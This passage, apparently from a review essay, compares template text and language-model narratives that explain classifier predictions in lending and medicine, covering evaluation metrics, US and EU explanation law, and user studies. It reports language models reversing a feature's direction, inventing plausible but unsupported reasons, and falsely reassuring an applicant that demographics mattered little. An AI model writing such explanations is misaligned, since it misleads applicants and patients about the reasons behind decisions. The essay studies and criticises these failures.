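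The narrative also invents a sequence of events in which the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, and then the other features shift the assessment one after another. The random forest doesn't use her features in that order, and SHAP averages over every possible order. The narrative's sequence is not an explanation by the standard of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Cedro and Martens quote. He warned that a recital of earlier events may explain nothing, because the events must be causally relevant.

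Their argument is stronger when they cite philosophers who hold that explaining something means fitting it into a wider pattern. A sentence such as "larger loans are harder to repay" fits the credit amount into such a pattern, but it explains the prediction only if the classifier follows that pattern too.

Their four prompt rules come from this argument. The rule about connecting words is based on reading research showing that unmarked breaks slow readers down. The rule about causes requires a narrative to "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms".

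The rule about mechanisms requires information that the prompt doesn't provide, so the language model can follow it only by drawing on general knowledge. The XAIstories prompt, to which Cedro and Martens added their rules, makes this worse by requiring the language model to look for an interpretation in the other features when a feature's effect has no simple explanation. Neither prompt allows the language model to write that the reason is unknown, or requires it to mark which statements come from outside the scores.

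### Counting causal phrases

To test whether a text gives causes, Cedro and Martens use the following measure, where a lower score is better:

Cause-effect measure = r / (number of causal phrases / number of words)²

Here r is the rate at which perplexity settles as sentences are added, as in the other curve-based measures. The 19 causal phrases range from clear markers of cause, such as "because", "due to" and "therefore", to looser ones, such as "given", "since" and "in turn".

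Their model narrative scores 223. They report that it contains one causal phrase, "as a result", but their ratio of 0.026 matches three in its 117 words. The other two are "therefore" and "in turn". "In turn" introduces the sentence about the car loan and the applicant's sex. Neither is an effect of her renting, so the measure counts "in turn" as causal when it isn't.

The meaningless text from Cedro and Martens's tests scores much higher. It has seven of the phrases in 64 words and would score 84 even with r at its upper limit of 1. One of its sentences, "Therefore, the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", contains two causal phrases but gives no cause for the outcome.

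The measure also misses real causal statements. "Glucose raised the predicted risk" expresses cause and effect with a verb, but it contains none of the 19 phrases, so the formula would divide by zero. All four freely worded texts about the 22-year-old that Cedro and Martens printed also lack these phrases. XAIstories' text suggests a reason for nearly every feature, using wording such as "which could suggest" and "led to", but contains none of the phrases.

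Because the formula squares the ratio, one word can change the score greatly. XAIstories' text has 184 words. It would score about 13,000 with one "therefore" added and an r of 0.38, which is roughly the generator's average on this dataset. A second "therefore" would improve the score to about 3,300 without adding any information.

This may be why the results are so erratic. XAIstories averaged 5,725 on Diabetes and 299,401 on Student. Adding the four rules improved its score on four of the six datasets and worsened it on the other two. For the version of Explingo without examples, the rules helped on two of the five datasets where a comparison is possible. None of the differences between generators on this measure is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the rule about mechanisms produced more causal phrases, let alone more true causes.

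### The model that learned asthma lowers risk

The main objection to a language model's reasons is that they come from general knowledge, which may have nothing to do with why the classifier uses a feature. A well-known case in medicine shows how important this difference can be.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The model associated asthma with a lower risk, a pattern that an earlier project had also found in the same data. Patients with asthma did die less often. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than made up for the added danger.

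All three kinds of reason have different answers here:

- The model reason is that patients with asthma died less often in the training data.
- The real-world reason is the intensive care, since asthma itself protects nobody from pneumonia.
- There is no justification for acting on the prediction. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that had kept the risk low.

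A template would produce something like "Asthma lowered the predicted risk." The sentence gives no reason, but it is correct. It is also useful, because it would alarm a doctor who read it and could lead the hospital to investigate before using the model.

Given the same score, a language model might reverse the direction and write that asthma raised the risk, as models often did with the absurd scores in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' experiment. The doctor would then see nothing wrong. The model might instead keep the direction and add a reassuring reason, such as that people with asthma see a doctor sooner. This could be worse than the template's lack of a reason, because it presents a warning sign as a medical finding. Or the model might correctly suggest that the hospital had treated these patients more intensively.

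Even if the language model gave the correct answer, it would be guessing. The scores don't show which patients went to intensive care because of their asthma, so the model couldn't determine from the prompt which of several plausible explanations was true. The case is also so well known that a current model was probably trained on text about it. A fair test would use a similar pattern from one hospital's unpublished records.

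Caruana and colleagues used a type of model that shows each feature's effect as a graph, so that doctors could find such patterns and remove them. The real-world reason came from people who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma. A language model could report this reason reliably only if someone put that knowledge in the prompt.

Some added reasons are easier to check than others. The Explingo Narratives text about the 22-year-old suggests that the model predicts lower risk for younger applicants. A developer can test this by altering only the ages of a few hundred applicants and checking whether their predicted risk changes. XAIstories' suggestion that a large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability" can't be tested this way, because the table has no column for confidence.

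### Whether the bank may use the applicant's sex

The 22-year-old's sex moved the prediction slightly towards good credit (−0.03). XAIstories' text downplays this effect and adds that the model relied more on her finances and situation than on personal demographics.

This reassurance is misleading because age is also a demographic feature, and it has the second-largest score. Age and sex together account for 43% of the absolute scores listed for her (0.15 of 0.35). Nothing in the prompt supported the claim about the model's focus. The claim reads as a justification because it implies that the bank judged her on proper grounds.

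An honest sentence would be "The model used your sex, which lowered your predicted risk by 3 percentage points." A reader could then ask why a man with the same finances would not have received that benefit. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, and it allows credit scoring systems to use age only under certain conditions. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, limits the assessment to relevant information about a borrower's income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances", which do not include sex. A real lender with this classifier would probably have no justification, and a text generator should not supply one.

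Van den Bulck and colleagues left sex out of the classifier, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclaimers that gender and race had played no role were accurate about the inputs. But Górski notes that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender. A classifier could then treat two groups differently without receiving the attribute, and the disclaimer would still be literally true.

A decision threshold also needs a justification, which attribution scores never provide. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%, and an applicant's is 30%. The scores explain how the prediction rose to 30%, but only the bank can explain why it should refuse someone who, according to its own classifier, will probably repay.

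### Checking reasons by perplexity

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to find unreasonable statements automatically. Their extractor put each reason a text gave into one sentence, and they measured the sentence's perplexity with a smaller language model. They expected false statements to be more surprising, and so to have higher perplexity. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

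Each reason was measured on its own because the surrounding text might have made it seem natural. A language model will readily continue a passage saying that exercise harms health with a similar claim. Without that context, the model should rate that claim as unlikely.

The researchers first tested this on 50 randomly chosen reasons. They discarded three that were facts about the data and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of the 47. It fell most for a reason about students' social lives, which may help or harm their grades, so the altered version wasn't clearly less reasonable.

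In the harder test, the researchers reversed the scores in the prompt and measured the perplexity of the reasons that language models then wrote. If perplexity could detect bad reasons, it should have risen for every model. The ranges below come from four runs, with perplexity computed using Llama 3 8B.

| Writer | Perplexity of reasons, true scores | Change with reversed scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
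| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Mistral Large | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |
| People | 85 to 92 | Not tested |

For Llama and Mistral, the reasons became less surprising when the scores were wrong. Measuring perplexity with a second model showed the same pattern. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the writing models generated the most plausible text they could, so a reason for a reversed score was rarely just the opposite of the original. In many cases the models had also changed the sign back, so there was nothing odd to detect.

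A better measure of plausibility would not solve the problem, because a plausible statement about the world can still misdescribe the classifier. "Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" is true and unsurprising, but the pneumonia model learned the opposite. A check that removed surprising statements would keep this sentence and might delete the correct description of the model. The check would therefore be most likely to fail when a classifier has learned something strange, which is when people most need an accurate description.

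### Reasons written by experts

A template can also give reasons if someone writes them. CrystalCandle lets developers add any number of sentence templates, with help from people who know the subject. Yang and colleagues, who built it, suggest using it to tell rejected credit card applicants the main reasons for the decision. The templates printed in their paper give only values and changes, such as a rise in views per job, but a developer could add a blank for a reason.

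The program could choose the reason based on the feature and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. With ten features, an expert would have to write 20 reasons, and a doctor or lawyer could check them all before anyone received a letter. If high glucose raised a patient's risk, the template might add "High glucose can be an early sign that the body is not regulating its blood sugar."

These are still real-world reasons. The expert's knowledge of why glucose matters in medicine doesn't establish why the classifier uses it. To claim more, the expert would have to examine the classifier, for instance by checking how its predictions change with glucose across many patients. One reason per direction can also be too few. A large loan might raise one applicant's risk because her income is low and another's because he has several other debts. A template that uses only the loan amount would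 give both the same reason.

Swartout's objection to canned text also applies. The reasons are separate from the program, so they can become wrong when the program changes. If a clinic retrains its classifier on new patients, glucose may stand in for a test that the clinic stopped recording, while the template keeps printing the old reason. Someone should review the reasons whenever the classifier changes.

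Writing the reasons beforehand lets a hospital find problems before it uses the model on patients, an advantage that no prompt offers. An expert who had to write a reason for "asthma, lowers the risk" would struggle to give one, whereas a language model would write a plausible reason for each patient. If nobody can find a good reason, the template can leave it out or state that the reason is unknown.

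A developer can combine the two approaches by giving a language model the approved reasons and instructing it to use no others. The final check is then a comparison of the text with a fixed list, which is much easier than judging whether a new reason is true.

### What lenders must explain in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must either state the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

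The regulation's official commentary doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. It also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The lender must name them even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

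US law therefore requires a true account of the main factors, but not real-world reasons or a justification. A plain template can provide this account. The reasons a language model adds bring no legal benefit. A letter that attributes the refusal to a feature that helped the applicant would give a false reason.

The commentary allows more than one method for choosing the factors. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same person, as can different base values in SHAP.

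The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty to give reasons as other lenders. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the right to reasons is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so only Congress can remove it.

### What European law adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions based on certain listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring, but most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient with a predicted risk of diabetes would often have no claim under Article 86.

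Scholars disagree about whether borrowers have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat credit scoring as covered. Górski points out that Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies to loans instead. Górski's reading fits the wording better, though "to the extent" could mean that Article 86 still applies where the Directive provides less.

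The dates are another reason for lenders to follow the Directive in December 2026. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including the one that defines them, to as late as December 2027, but it didn't propose postponing Article 86. It is therefore uncertain how far people can rely on the right in Article 86 before the definition applies.

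Under the Directive, a borrower whose assessment involved automated processing of personal data can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski admits that the meaning of these terms is "anything but clear" and looks for guidance in EU data protection law, which uses similar wording.

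Courts have interpreted that law differently. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not their effect in one person's case, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know how the company used their data to reach a particular result. The court said that a formula alone is not enough, but that showing how much different data would have changed the result might be.

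That ruling concerns how a result came about, so it calls for something close to a model reason. Górski proposes that courts read the Directive as also requiring a legal justification, but this is not yet settled law. The strongest support for the proposal is official guidance on automated decisions, under which a company should explain why it considers the categories of data pertinent. To meet that standard, a lender would need to give its own reason for using each feature, and could not just ask a language model why age might matter to a bank. The lender could write its reasons once, have a lawyer check them and print them in every letter.

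## What the two kinds of text do for readers

Researchers have measured three effects of explanations on readers that are easy to confuse. Preference is whether readers like a text or find it convincing. Understanding is whether they can answer questions about the prediction after reading the text. Decision quality is whether they then make better choices, such as ignoring a classifier's advice when it is wrong.

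A text can do well on the first and badly on the other two, since a patient may find a false reason convincing and act on it.

The results also depend on what the researchers compared the text with. Several studies compare a narrative with a SHAP chart. If the narrative does better, a template might have done better too, since neither requires the reader to interpret a chart. A direct comparison of templates and language models requires a study that gives readers both kinds of text about the same prediction.

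### What the 93% figure measures

Martens and colleagues report that members of the public found XAIstories' narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 66 who finished the questionnaire and passed an attention check. Each person read narratives about two predictions and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction.

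The paper describes the narratives as "more convincing", but these respondents had no other explanation to compare them with. The figure therefore shows that people rarely object to a fluent story, not that they prefer it to a template or a chart. The respondents also didn't see the SHAP scores, so they couldn't tell whether a story matched the model or reversed the direction of a feature's effect. A careful reader could catch a mistake about the applicant's data, as in the printed example of a refused loan that puts the applicant in "their own house" although the table lists the housing as rented.

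A group of 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network answered the same question with the SHAP scores in front of them, and 77.8% of their answers were yes. Being able to check the stories may explain part of the drop, though experts also differ from the public in other ways. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. Only 38.9% of the group felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected this benefit for a general audience.

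In a separate survey about images, 82 people wrote their own explanation of why a classifier had mislabelled a photo and then read one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had information about which part of the photo had caused the mistake, people found its text at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. Without that information, the figure was 66.8%. Most of the text's appeal therefore didn't depend on information about what the classifier had done.

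In a study by Slack and colleagues, most health workers preferred TalkToModel to a point-and-click dashboard. The study compared typing questions with clicking, so it did not test template wording against freer prose.

### A template and a language model side by side

In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Pourghasem (2025) directly compared the two kinds of text. The classifier recognised activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensor data. Twelve people, three of them familiar with explanation methods, each judged 12 cases. For each case they saw a template text and a language-model text, both with charts of the attribution scores.

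Readers preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of the 144 responses. Experts preferred the template in 6% of their responses, and other readers preferred it in 11% of theirs. The remaining responses favoured neither.

The nine non-experts also rated the template as less faithful, even though code had filled it in directly from the scores. The language model had needed correcting, because an early version treated a high attribution score for upward acceleration as meaning that the person had accelerated upwards. Pourghasem had to add an instruction to stop this. The thesis suggests that the template's lack of clarity lowered its ratings on everything else. If so, a bank can't use customers' ratings to check whether its letters are accurate.

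The preference is less certain than the very small p-values suggest, because the tests treat the responses as independent although they came from only 12 people. The texts also differed in content. The non-experts' template named only the top three features, while the language model could describe periods when the scores stayed high, which one expert found especially helpful. A row of loan data has no such periods, so part of this advantage may not carry over to tables.

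### What clinicians prefer

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a model that predicts psychosis risk from interview transcripts. They asked 28 clinical experts to rate each explanation format from 1 to 5 for interpretability.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
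| Chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Narrative about one symptom | 4.08 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence, copied out | 4.25 |
| Chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The chart with a narrative came first, but the differences among the top four formats were not significant. For one of the four, the software copied the sentence in the interview summary that had most influenced the prediction, so the explanation required no new writing. A language model had written the summary, but the sentence was part of the classifier's input. The narratives were riskier, because an automatic check found that about 7% of their statements contradicted the source.

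Some of the experts wanted less prose. Of the 20 comments that Fong and colleagues analysed, six asked for a graph with text and four asked for something more concise. One expert wrote, "Instead of a paragraph of text, I'd like dot points," which a template can produce easily.

The questionnaire may have encouraged high marks, because it described the system's accuracy as "very exciting" and invited respondents to get involved in the paper as clinical advisors. That wouldn't obviously favour one format over another, but it is a reason not to read a 4.3 as an independent endorsement.

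In NEURON, a language model rather than clinicians gave the "human-aligned" ratings, which averaged 0.807 for the narratives and 0.558 for a plain written list of SHAP scores. The two were almost equal on faithfulness (0.76 and 0.75), and the narratives scored higher overall mostly because they were rated more useful and better at helping readers make sense of the case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to repeat the assessment with health professionals.

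Clinicians also tend to like explanations that confirm what they already believe. One of the cardiovascular professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed approved of a SHAP chart because its top feature "matches what I would have guessed". Agreement with experience can be a sign that a model is sound, but clinicians with this preference would also favor a text that had silently reversed the direction of a surprising effect, such as the lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma.

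### Whether readers understand the prediction

Martens and colleagues tested understanding as well as preference. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer four questions about credit predictions. Each question appeared twice, once with a GPT-4 story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
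| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that fits the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. On the first task, where the gap was 50 points, the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so readers could look for the option that resembled it. The second task is a better test, because readers had to work out something that the text may not have stated. The stories helped there too, though a third of readers still got it wrong.

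The format may not explain the whole difference, because each question was about a different applicant and some cases may have been easier. The last task measures agreement with the model, and agreeing is a good decision only if the model is right.

When asked which format was quicker to understand, 72.1% of people chose the stories, but answering with them took about 10% longer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

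The survey did not include a template explanation. A template sentence such as "Credit amount raised the predicted risk" would also have spared readers from working out what the bars in the chart meant, so it might have produced much of the same gain.

Feldhus and colleagues did include one, in a study of text classifiers. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw a film review or news article with an explanation and had to guess the classifier's prediction. They then rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

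| Measure | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, news articles | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, film reviews | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Helpfulness, news articles | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding, film reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news articles | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

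Readers rated GPT-3.5's texts highest on both datasets, but these texts led to the most correct guesses on only one. On the news articles, readers scored two points lower with GPT-3.5's texts. That gap could easily be chance, but it is not the improvement one would expect from the ratings.

The ratings from people who had guessed wrong are more worrying. For news articles, they still rated GPT-3.5's texts 5.10 for ease of understanding and the template 3.89. Readers who misunderstood the template at least had some warning, because they found it harder to read.

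GPT-3.5 did much better on film reviews that the classifier had mislabelled. Readers guessed the wrong label correctly 84.7% of the time with its texts and 63.9% with the template. It had read the reviews as well as the scores, and it questioned 55% of these wrong predictions without any instruction to do so. This may have made the test easier, because a text that doubts the prediction gives away that the label is the unexpected one. It would still be a useful habit in practice. A template reports the reasons for an absurd prediction in the same tone as any other, unless a developer has written a rule to flag it. (On mislabelled news articles, the template did better, at 69.4% against 64.5%.)

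Each participant read 340 explanations, so this is one of the few tests long enough for people to tire of fixed wording. The eight who answered a final questionnaire gave an average of 4.25 out of 5 to the idea that more diverse sentences would be useful in the templates. But they also rated the templates 4.00 for being concise and quick to read, compared with 2.38 for GPT-3.5's texts. A loan officer with fifty files to get through might reasonably prefer the templates despite their repetition. The study doesn't report whether participants' guesses got worse as they went on.

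### Accepting advice and making better decisions

An explanation can change people's decisions without improving them. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about short written cases, saw a system's advice, and then decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with both a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation.

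The clinical explanation increased acceptance the most. Junior doctors, for example, moved 51% of the way towards the advice when they saw only the result, 59% when they also saw the chart, and 73% when they saw the result, the chart and the clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance.

Moving towards the advice improves a decision only when the advice is right. A doctor who gave up a correct decision for a wrong recommendation would also raise the acceptance score. Doctors who received the clinical explanation also had more information, because they saw it in addition to the chart. The experiment supports giving clinicians medical context, but it can't show whether a template or a language model should write it.

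Other results confirm that how much people like or trust an explanation can differ from how much it helps their decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which clinicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy in its title, yet participants trusted the system less when it showed feature contributions than when it showed the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations made no significant difference to health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

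The clearest evidence on decisions comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs of skin rather than tables. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI prediction, which was right for ten images and wrong for two. The prediction came with a confidence figure alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

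| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Language-model text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The text made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. People still did best overall with the text because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, they did 4.8 points better with the text when the AI was right and a further 6.5 points worse when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would stop helping overall if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. That threshold should be higher when one kind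 of mistake is worse than the other, such as missing a cancer.

GPT-4V rarely described a feature that wasn't in the picture, but it more often treated an ambiguous feature as clear evidence. In one case, the classifier had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A layperson could see the uneven shape in the photo and feel that they had checked the explanation. Xu and colleagues say the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A more cautious text might therefore do less damage.

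The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease. Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. But without help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The comparison with medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, since the students deferred to the AI more.

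The physicians were no more accurate with the language model's text than with the prediction alone. Their first answers improved by 17.7 points with the text and by about 26 without it, a difference that wasn't significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the text, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

### Dull and accurate, or persuasive and wrong

The skin study tested texts that argued for a wrong prediction. A loan letter can also mislead readers by giving a false reason for a correct prediction. Neither the choice of generator nor the accuracy of the text protects readers from both problems.

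Even a perfectly accurate template gives the reasons behind a wrong prediction, and readers may believe them. In the skin study, a wrong prediction shown without an explanation lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 points, about 70% of the drop with the language model's text. Plain wording might reduce the extra harm from that text, but it can't remove the harm from the prediction itself.

When the prediction is right and the text is wrong, the result depends on how often the text is wrong and how many people absorb it. Suppose half of all applicants learn from a template whether their credit history helped or hurt them and the rest learn nothing, while 80% absorb the content of a more readable letter. These shares are invented, but the table uses the sign accuracies that Van den Bulck and colleagues measured for German Credit.

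| Letter | Sign accuracy | Learn the right direction | Believe the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 78 of 100 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 48 of 100 | 32 |

With the more accurate model, 28 more applicants learn the truth than with the template and two believe something false, which many banks would accept. With the weaker model, slightly fewer learn the truth than with the template, and almost a third are misled. If a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, the readable letter needs a sign accuracy above about 81% to be better than the template. If a false belief does five times as much harm, the letter needs about 94%.

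There are good reasons to give false beliefs extra weight. An applicant who can't follow a template knows it and can ask the bank. One who has read a clear but false reason has no cause to ask, and may spend a year fixing something that had counted in their favour. Readers' impressions were also a poor guide to whether a text had informed them correctly. GPT-3.5's texts got high ease ratings from readers who had guessed wrong, and Pourghasem's correct template got low faithfulness ratings.

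Experts have more knowledge to check a text against, but they can still be persuaded by a flawed one. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor says that a plausible explanation would "obviously" require a rethink. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained substantial errors. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites another study in which explanations increased acceptance of recommendations whether or not they were correct.

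The template's advantage also depends on clear wording. The example assumes a template that names the outcome each feature pushed towards, which TalkToModel's doesn't.

Dull text also does more harm in some settings than in others. If a nurse ignores a hospital alert, a patient may go untreated, whereas a loan applicant who stops reading a letter is no worse informed than before opening it.

None of these experiments compared two texts about the same tabular prediction with a known error put into one of them, so the example's key numbers are still guesses. A lender could measure them by giving volunteers invented applications and letters in both styles, reversing the stated direction of one feature's effect in some letters, and asking what the applicant should change before reapplying. The lender could then count how many people each style informed and how many it misled.

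Staff who make decisions themselves are somewhat protected against over-relying on the AI if they form their own judgement before seeing its suggestion. In the skin study, more physicians always followed the AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgement. The increase was 19 percentage points when the suggestion came with a language model's text. A bank could have loan officers record a provisional decision before they open the explanation, whether it comes from a template or a language model.
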